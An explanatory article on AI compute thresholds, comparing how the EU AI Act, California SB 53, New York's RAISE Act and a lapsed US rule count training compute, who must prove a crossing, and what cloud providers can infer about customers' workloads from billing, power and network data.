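# Should AI compute thresholds cover every workload or only those shown to cross them?

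## What does a compute threshold count, and what are the choices of scope?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Governments use such thresholds to separate a few very large models from the many small ones. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the company that provides the model.

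A data centre full of AI chips may be running a training job that exceeds a compute threshold, hundreds of jobs far below it, or a chatbot answering its users, and these look the same from outside the building. A regulator can place duties on everyone who uses such a facility, or only on jobs shown to exceed the threshold. There are also intermediate rules based on how many chips a company can use, regardless of what it does with them.

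### Operations, speed and capacity

Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine can work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. The same chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

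Some rules measure chips instead of work. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score at either precision. EU guidance on training compute counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who moves a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore perform up to twice as many FLOP per hour on the same chips, with no change in their TPP.

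Other proposals express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds some limits set in FLOP and others in FLOP/s or chips. One proposal regulates both training above 10^22 FLOP and clusters above 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about 50 years to perform 10^25. The size of a particular job can't be determined from capacity alone, because it also depends on how long the chips run.

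### Which work counts

A workload is one computing job on a set of chips. A training workload exposes a model to data and adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine the model's outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on how it built its Llama 3 language models, describes the two usual stages. In pre-training, the massive first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and a different company often does it.

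Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. One answer takes very little computation, but a popular service produces so many that its total inference compute can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much of this compute belongs in the total. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, asks providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% in their data and they thought it impractical to measure a model again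 each time someone fine-tunes it. Developers have put much more compute into post-training since those 2024 figures, so a pre-training count probably misses a larger share now.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission describes two methods and lets providers choose. One starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the approximation is:

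C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Models known as mixtures of experts use only part of their parameters for each token. For those, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts only the active parameters into the formula. Using the full count would overestimate the compute.

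Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test, because Meta published what both methods need. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with Meta's figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The figure is almost four times the EU threshold and well below the 10^26 threshold in several American measures.

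The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the workload achieves. Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model in the Llama 3.1 model card, or about 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Utilisation was 41% in the main configuration of 16,384 chips. Multiplying these chip-seconds by the utilisation and a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second gives about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 19% above the other estimate. Downtime probably explains part of the gap, because the utilisation figure covers only the time when the chips are working, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period.

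The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported estimate, so a difference of that size is acceptable. But an outsider would not know the 41% figure. The Commission assumes 50% in two of its worked examples. With that assumption, the Llama estimate rises to 5.5 × 10^25, and the 3.8 × 10^25 from the first method falls just outside the margin.

One of those worked examples looks further off. The European Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100-hours. The formula 6 × P × D gives the same figure only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. More likely, the real utilisation was far below the assumed 50%, or the chips spent many of those hours on something other than updating that model. Estimates based on chip-hours and a guessed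 utilisation can evidently be wrong by much more than 30%.

Different people hold the facts that each method needs. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, which outsiders usually learn only if the developer publishes them. The chip's peak speed is public. The data centre's operator knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. If the developer rents its chips, the operator is a cloud company, which needs these figures for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies can also collect basic technical data on how their hardware is used, though they normally can't see a customer's code or data. The developer can measure utilisation directly, while the cloud company has to estimate it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own clusters, so no separate cloud company had records that a regulator could compare with Meta's.

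### Why regulators chose compute

Even with these uncertainties, training compute is easier to measure than most things a regulator might want to know about a model. It is a single quantity that a developer can easily calculate from information it already has. Companies plan the size of a model and its training data before they commit thousands of chips to a run, so they can estimate the total in advance. A rule can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft of the model, during training.

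Because compute use rises with spending, a threshold can also spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and that for a 10^26 run about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. But Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for danger.

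### Three scopes, applied to three jobs

Blanket coverage applies a duty to every workload or customer in a class, whatever the size of the job. For example, a rule could require every customer who rents AI chips to prove their identity. Under a capacity test, the duty depends on how many chips someone can use, not what they run. Per-workload proof applies the duty only to a job that someone has shown to cross the threshold.

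Three example workloads show the differences. The small job trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which *ÜberWeb* puts at 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 550 times below the EU threshold and would cost around $13,000 on Heim and Koessler's scale. The frontier run is Llama 3.1 405B, although the largest runs have grown since 2024. In the hypothetical inference service, a company uses 16,384 H100s, as many as Meta used for Llama, only to answer users' questions. The capacity test assumes a limit of 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s at peak speed, which is one of the limits listed in *How to Catch a GPU*.

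| Job | Blanket coverage of everyone who uses AI chips | Capacity test at 10^17 FLOP/s | Per-workload proof at 10^25 training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training job | In scope | Depends on the number of chips | Out of scope |
| Frontier training run | In scope | In scope | In scope once someone has shown the total |
| Large inference service | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |

Whether the capacity test covers the small job depends on how many chips its developer uses. At 40% utilisation, the job needs about 12,600 H100-hours. On 64 chips it takes eight days and stays under the limit, while on 128 chips it takes four days and exceeds the limit, though the model is the same. The test would also cover a company with a large cluster even if it never trained anything bigger than this.

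The inference service shows the opposite problem. Its training compute is zero, but even at 10% utilisation its chips would perform 10^25 operations in about ten weeks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. Whether that is a gap depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to find out who is building very capable models, leaving the service out is correct, and a capacity test that includes it produces a false positive by wrongly treating it as above the threshold. If the rule is about how companies use such models, the service may be the workload that matters most.

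Whether inference compute counts towards a model's training total can also depend on how the output is later used. Developers often use one model to write training text for another. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate that text counts towards the new model's total if the text is not publicly accessible, including the compute for any samples the developer discarded. Someone monitoring only the chips therefore could not tell whether an inference job counts.

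### Duty, monitoring and proof

People who argue about "covering" workloads often mix up three questions: who has the duty, whom the regulator monitors, and who must prove that a job crossed the threshold. The answers can differ within one rule. With income tax, for example, employers in many countries report the wages of all their staff, including people who earn too little to owe any tax, so the monitoring is much wider than the duty to pay.

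With compute, the gap between what a rule covers and what must be checked can be even wider. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes what a full proof would require if a law bound only developers who train above some limit and a developer wanted to show that it had stayed below it. The developer would have to provide verified records of all the workloads in its data centres, show that none of them contributed to a run above the limit, and show that the operations add up to the total capacity of the chips, with idle time accounted for. The paper calls this compute accounting. The records would include workloads the law does not cover, such as simulations and chatbots.

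A narrow duty can also come with very little monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the thresholds of three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all three relied on companies' self-reported figures, without an independent technical check.

The burden of proof matters most when records are poor. If a company ran 20,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, its chips performed about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold of 10^25. The company crossed the threshold if all of that was one training run, but not if it was all ordinary inference for users. If it cannot document what the chips did, it probably has no obligations under the threshold when the regulator must prove the crossing, but it has all the legal obligations of a frontier developer when it must prove that it stayed below.

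## Who must show that a threshold was crossed under existing laws?

Under the EU AI Act and the laws of California and New York, the developer calculates its own training compute and decides whether it is above the threshold. A developer that decides it is below the threshold normally reports nothing. A regulator that doubts this conclusion then has to find evidence of the crossing, mostly in the developer's own records. The laws differ in which records a developer must keep and how easily a regulator can get them.

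| Measure | Training threshold | Company-size test | Does the developer report its total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25 floating-point operations | None | Yes, if it is above the threshold |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
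| US reporting rule proposed in 2024, never adopted | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | None | It would have reported planned runs and clusters every quarter |

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Someone first has to establish that the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. The burden of proof then shifts to the provider, which has to show that its model is an exception.

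Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider should estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission under *Article 52* (European Commission text, consolidated to 27 July 2026). The notification contains the total, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. A company planning a model like Llama 3.1 405B today could report 3.8 × 10^25 before training it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider sends no notification, but it should keep tracking compute throughout the model's life because later fine-tuning adds to the total.

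A provider can accept that its model crossed the threshold and still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and that evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Safety measures don't help its case, because the Commission considers a risky model risky even with safeguards. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

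This procedure could be used much more often. The guidelines treat "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, while the 10^25 figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that the Commission had not committed to one by April. As the best models move further beyond 10^25, more providers just above it can plausibly argue that their models are far from the frontier. Each argument needs an individual decision, which a simple numerical threshold was supposed to avoid.

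#### What the AI Office can check

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists its powers to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Evaluating a model's capabilities won't reveal how many operations went into training it, so the Office depends on documents for that total.

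Many providers below the threshold must also keep such documents. Annex XI of the act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models, including the compute used to train them. Under the Commission's guidelines, most language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP count as general-purpose. A company that trained a chatbot model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP must therefore document its training compute and provide the figure on request.

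The documentation duty has two weaknesses. First, for a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only the operations that directly update its parameters, but the total that decides whether it has systemic risk also includes other computation, such as generating private training text. The documented figure can therefore be lower than the total compared with the threshold. Second, providers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from the duty unless the model has systemic risk. A developer who releases an open model just below 10^25 operations may have no binding duty to keep the record that would show whether the model crossed the threshold, although the non-binding guidelines still expect developers to document their estimates.

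The Office can also learn of a crossing from someone else. *Article 90* of the European Union's act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Office when they have reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Whistleblowers are probably more useful than those companies, because a developer's engineers know how many tokens and chip-hours a run took and its customers usually don't.

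#### Modified and unreleased models

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines set the line at one third of the compute used to train the original model, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25. If the company cannot be expected to know the original total and cannot estimate it, the line for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in this example is therefore below the line if the original developer published its compute, and above it if the figure is secret and impossible to estimate.

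The act applies less clearly to models that never reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying argues that this makes it uncertain whether the act's duties apply to a dangerous model that a laboratory is still testing. The Commission's guidelines reduce the uncertainty. The Commission expects notification before training ends, and it counts a model as on the market when a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. But a model that stays in the laboratory could far exceed the 10^25 threshold without clearly having a provider in the legal sense.

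### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers a "frontier developer", which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the law includes integer operations, a developer can't reduce its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The EU act mentions only floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for them.)

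Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, mainly publishing a report when they release a model and telling the state about critical safety incidents. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties, while a company with $10 billion in revenue and a largest run of 9 × 10^25 has none. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

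The revenue criterion is much easier to check than the compute threshold, because companies have accounts, often audited ones. California's SB 53 sets no method for estimating compute and no permitted error, and it does not require developers to disclose the result, even in the reports they publish. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law, for up to $1 million per violation, but would have to show that the developer had passed 10^26. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their job is to assess or manage the risk of safety incidents, so the engineers who keep track of a training run may not be covered. The law also provides for the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions each year, and the department may recommend updates, as the National Law Review notes. That review could change the threshold, but it does not check any company's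 total.

When the legislature passed New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million for a single model. The final version replaces that test with definitions close to California's, including the $500 million revenue criterion. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The filings give New York a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, but a company that estimates its largest run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations has no reason to file.

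Zhang's commentary for Huxiu says that Illinois SB 315 explicitly lists development among its triggers, though the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment. The commentary does not give the act's compute or revenue thresholds, but it mentions annual third-party audits, which California does not require. An auditor could compare a developer's estimate with its training logs and chip records, which nobody has to do under the California law. But audits of this kind normally begin once a company accepts that the law covers it, so they would more easily find mistakes by large developers than catch a company that wrongly left itself out.

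### The federal reporting rule that never took effect

The United States briefly had a national threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order also covered anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster, whatever they intended to run on it.

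In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to conduct a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would then have sent them questions about topics such as security and safety tests, and they would have had 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final.

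The cluster threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The government would have known who had such a cluster.

The proposal still relied on companies to report their own clusters and runs, but a cluster is harder to hide or miscount than the total compute used in training. It needs a building, a large power supply and tens of thousands of chips bought from a supplier. The bureau could have used the cluster reports to decide which owners to question, even when an owner claimed that every run stayed below 10^26. Neither the EU act nor the California law requires a similar report.

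### A total just below the line

Suppose a provider plans a model with 100 billion parameters (P) and 15 trillion training tokens (D). The formula 6 × P × D gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25. With the 30% error that the European Commission's guidelines allow, the true total could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The provider uses its own "best judgement" to decide whether the estimate is that accurate.

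The choice of method could decide whether this developer has to notify. If the two methods differed by 19%, as the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B did, the developer's chip records would give 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The guidelines contain no rule for cases where two acceptable methods give results on opposite sides of the threshold, and a developer who would rather not notify has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

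The developer could also easily use up the 10^24 FLOP it has left for everything after pre-training. If it generates training text with another model of 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so 5 trillion tokens would exhaust the allowance. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that keeps one in ten would reach the threshold with only 500 billion tokens kept. If it published all the generated text, that compute would no longer count, and the total for the same model would fall back to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

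If the developer sends no notification and the true total turns out to be 1.1 × 10^25, the 30% does not appear to help by raising the legal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25, because it only describes how accurate an estimate should be. The developer's duties would have begun when the model met the condition for systemic risk, and the Commission could designate the model and fine the developer for the missing notification. But Article 101 of the act allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, so an honest, documented estimate within the permitted error would probably be a good defence against a fine, though not against the duties.

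The Commission would also find it hard to prove that the threshold was crossed. If its estimate were also accurate only to within 30%, the estimate would have to exceed about 1.43 × 10^25 for the whole range to lie above the threshold. A developer would need an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 to be safely under it. Between those two figures, an estimate of that accuracy could not settle the question, and the outcome would depend on who has to prove the point. Detailed training logs, which the developer holds, could narrow the range.

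The band is fairly narrow, though. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is far outside it. A developer with a model of that size could report a total below 10^25 only by leaving out most of the compute, which would be hard to explain as a rounding error. Self-reporting is therefore much more reliable well above the threshold than close to it, provided that the developer is honest or the regulator can get the records.

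A developer that estimates its total at 9 × 10^25 operations has less to show in California or New York. Neither state requires it to document the estimate, and the attorney general would have to prove that the true total was above 10^26. It is also less settled there which operations count toward the total. If the developer also used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to generate private training text, its total would be 1.05 × 10^26 under the Commission's method. California's definition doesn't mention generating text, so the developer could argue that its total is still 9 × 10^25 and that the law doesn't apply.

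### Challenges so far

No regulator in Europe or the United States is publicly known to have challenged a developer's compute estimate. The closest thing to a test came in August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which Huxiu reports as the day a Commission vice-president publicly confirmed them.

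One set of requests dealt with the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq's account mentions no questions about training compute. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the Office expected companies to have checked for themselves whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office therefore seems to have started from companies' own classifications, and a provider that wrongly classified its model as below 10^25 would presumably not have received the additional questions.

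Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) argues more broadly that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, since providers' own criteria still partly determine even what "frontier" means. This is only half true of the compute threshold. The law sets the number, and the Commission's guidelines specify in some detail what to count, but the provider controls the estimate that is compared with the threshold.

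The estimates could still be wrong despite the lack of a public dispute. Enforcement in the EU had been possible for only about four months by December 2026, and the Office prefers to settle problems informally. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office plans to continue technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. The Office could correct an estimate in such a discussion without the public learning of it.

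## What can a cloud provider establish about one customer's workload?

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider that owns them also has records containing evidence about the developer's training runs. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators use providers much as they use banks, which check their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A provider could then compare what a developer claims about a run with what the hardware did. Usually, though, the provider can show only how large a run could have been, because it doesn't have the information needed to establish the actual size.

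### What the provider can see

The coarsest records are the bills, which list which chips a customer reserved and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the provider creates them. The bills show how much computing the customer could have done but not how much it did, because customers pay for reserved chips even when the chips are idle.

The provider also runs the data centre's network and power supply. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so the traffic between machines shows which of them are working on the same job. Power use shows when they are busy, but it doesn't rise in strict proportion to the number of operations. The provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip before using it to estimate compute. Internet traffic helps distinguish training from running a chatbot, because a chatbot exchanges data with its users all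 day, while a large training run usually produces little.

The chips report more detail, such as how busy their processing cores are and how quickly data moves in and out of memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected this kind of data to understand and improve their services. But some customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they control all the software. The provider may then have only the power and network data.

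Readings from a chip can also mislead. The standard utilisation figure on Nvidia's chips is the share of time in which the chip is doing any work. It can be close to 100% while the chip performs only 40% of its peak operations, and a compute estimate depends on the share of peak operations. Other tools come closer to that share by measuring how active the chip's matrix-multiplication units are. Very detailed measurement can slow a job too much to be practical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring system that made a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

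The provider could answer most of the remaining questions from the customer's code, training data and settings. With the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), it could calculate the training compute as 6 × P × D. But under their terms of service, providers look at this material only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable. They suggest that security features in newer chips could let a customer prove particular facts about a job without revealing the rest, though nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

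### 2,000 chips for 90 days

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the most that these chips could perform is:

2,000 × (7.78 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, close to the 41% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the total is about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the earlier figure is above it, but the customer's bill is the same in both cases.

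Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles both figures:

| | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for all 90 days | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

To reach 10^25 with 16-bit arithmetic, the customer would need 65% utilisation, which would be unusually high for a large training run. With 8-bit arithmetic, it would need only 33%. Real 8-bit runs usually keep some operations at 16 bits and achieve a smaller share of the higher peak, so the total for such a run would probably fall between the two figures in the bottom row, which are on either side of the threshold.

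Bills are much more useful for ruling customers out than for showing that they crossed the threshold. Even at 8-bit peak speed, a customer needs about 650 H100s to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days. A customer who rents fewer for that long cannot have crossed it with that rental alone. A provider can therefore clear the great majority of its customers without looking at what they run.

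Network data can show that some of the others stayed below the threshold. If the 2,000 chips worked as four separate groups of 500 that exchanged no data, each group could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations, even at 8-bit peak speed. If all 2,000 worked together, the provider needs readings from the chips. If those readings show 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, the chips performed about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

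That still doesn't prove the customer trained a model above the threshold. The customer may have trained one model for 45 days and an unrelated one for the next 45, using about 5.4 × 10^24 operations on each. A pause in the middle would suggest two runs, but developers also pause and restart a single run, as Meta often had to do with Llama. Some of the operations may have gone into evaluations or failed experiments, which the European Commission excludes from the total. Heim and colleagues therefore treat even measured compute as an upper limit on the size of a single workload.

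A provider's records can also understate the legal total, because that total covers all the compute used on a model, while the records cover only a customer's account. A developer might have already used 5 × 10^24 operations on a model elsewhere, then use 6.2 × 10^24 more during the rental. The model's total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but the provider's records would show a job well below it.

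### How workload classification works

Workload classification means using data such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity to infer what kind of job is running. It is possible because training, unlike inference, involves working backwards through the model and updating its parameters. When thousands of chips train one model, they also have to combine their results after each step. These operations repeat for weeks and leave a regular pattern in the power and network data.

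Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could classify workloads. It would first list the combinations of chips and networking on which a customer could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed, and ignore customers who rent anything smaller. Next, it would run or simulate known jobs on those systems and record the signals from each. It could use these labelled examples to write simple rules, such as a minimum number of chips with steady activity, or to train a classifier to find the distinguishing patterns. It would test the rules or classifier before applying them to customers' jobs.

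A typical classifier cuts the readings into windows of perhaps 30 seconds and calculates features of each window, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. It then estimates the probability that the window contains training. The provider flags the job if this probability is above a cut-off that the provider chooses. With a lower cut-off, the provider misses less training but wrongly flags more customers.

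The provider would also verify the customer's identity and ask what the job is for. It would then only have to check whether the signals fit that declared use. Kimpson (2026) used such a check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* to find all 188 scored episodes of hidden training on a single chip running a very small model. If the signals don't match the declared use, the provider could ask for an explanation before reporting anything to a regulator. For example, a customer accused of one large run might show that it had trained several smaller models.

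### How accurate is it?

Heim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95% for classifying workloads, as does *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the data behind this figure, which came from 3,430 jobs that researchers ran and labelled themselves, using ten well-known neural networks. The classifiers apparently had to recognise which network a job was using. A provider enforcing a training threshold has to tell training from inference, and these results don't show how well it could do that.

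In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could identify training from nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their 1,404 jobs covered training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled about 3% of everything else as training. On undisguised jobs, it was at least 99% accurate even on a type of chip that the researchers had left out of its training data.

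In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reported similar results from electric current alone. The researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The parameter update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise.

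Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly identified an average of 92% of disguised jobs when it had not seen that type of disguise before. Against people who had studied how an earlier version worked, the figure fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48–88% for a fourth. Adding a rule designed with that disguise in mind raised this to at least 98%. These results are more encouraging than the evidence available in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* could cite no systematic test against deliberate evasion. They also suggest that a provider should expect to miss some disguises the first time it encounters them.

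Nobody appears to have published an accuracy figure for frontier-scale jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and their experiments took about 117 chip-hours in total. The customer with 2,000 H100s would use that much in three and a half minutes, and Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B used about 260,000 times as much.

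Larger jobs may be easier to recognise. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, because the traffic between chips provided additional signals. They also cite a study of Microsoft's cloud that found consistent differences between the power patterns of training and inference across large data centres. A provider would also have months of readings from a frontier run, so it would not have to rely on any one window.

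A long recording doesn't help if the classifier makes the same mistake throughout. An unusual inference service that looks like training for 30 seconds will probably look like training all month. Frontier developers write much of their own software and change their methods often, so the patterns a provider learned from last year's jobs may not fit this year's. The provider would also have very few real frontier runs to learn from. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high, because a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

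Reinforcement learning makes a classifier's results harder to interpret. During this training, the model generates answers that are then scored. Generating them is inference, and developers often run it on separate chips. This inference contributes to the finished model's capabilities, so it probably counts toward the EU total. A provider that added up the compute only from chips labelled as training would therefore underestimate the training compute, even if every label were correct.

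### Splitting a run

Splitting means dividing one large run into parts that each stay under a threshold. A developer could run the parts one after another or at the same time, using several accounts or several providers. Banks face the same problem when customers break a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. A single provider can fairly easily add up one customer's work across its own data centres, but it cannot see the work that the customer does with a competitor.

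Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could nevertheless catch most splitting if they shared a little information. They ran no experiment and report no case in which a provider used the method.

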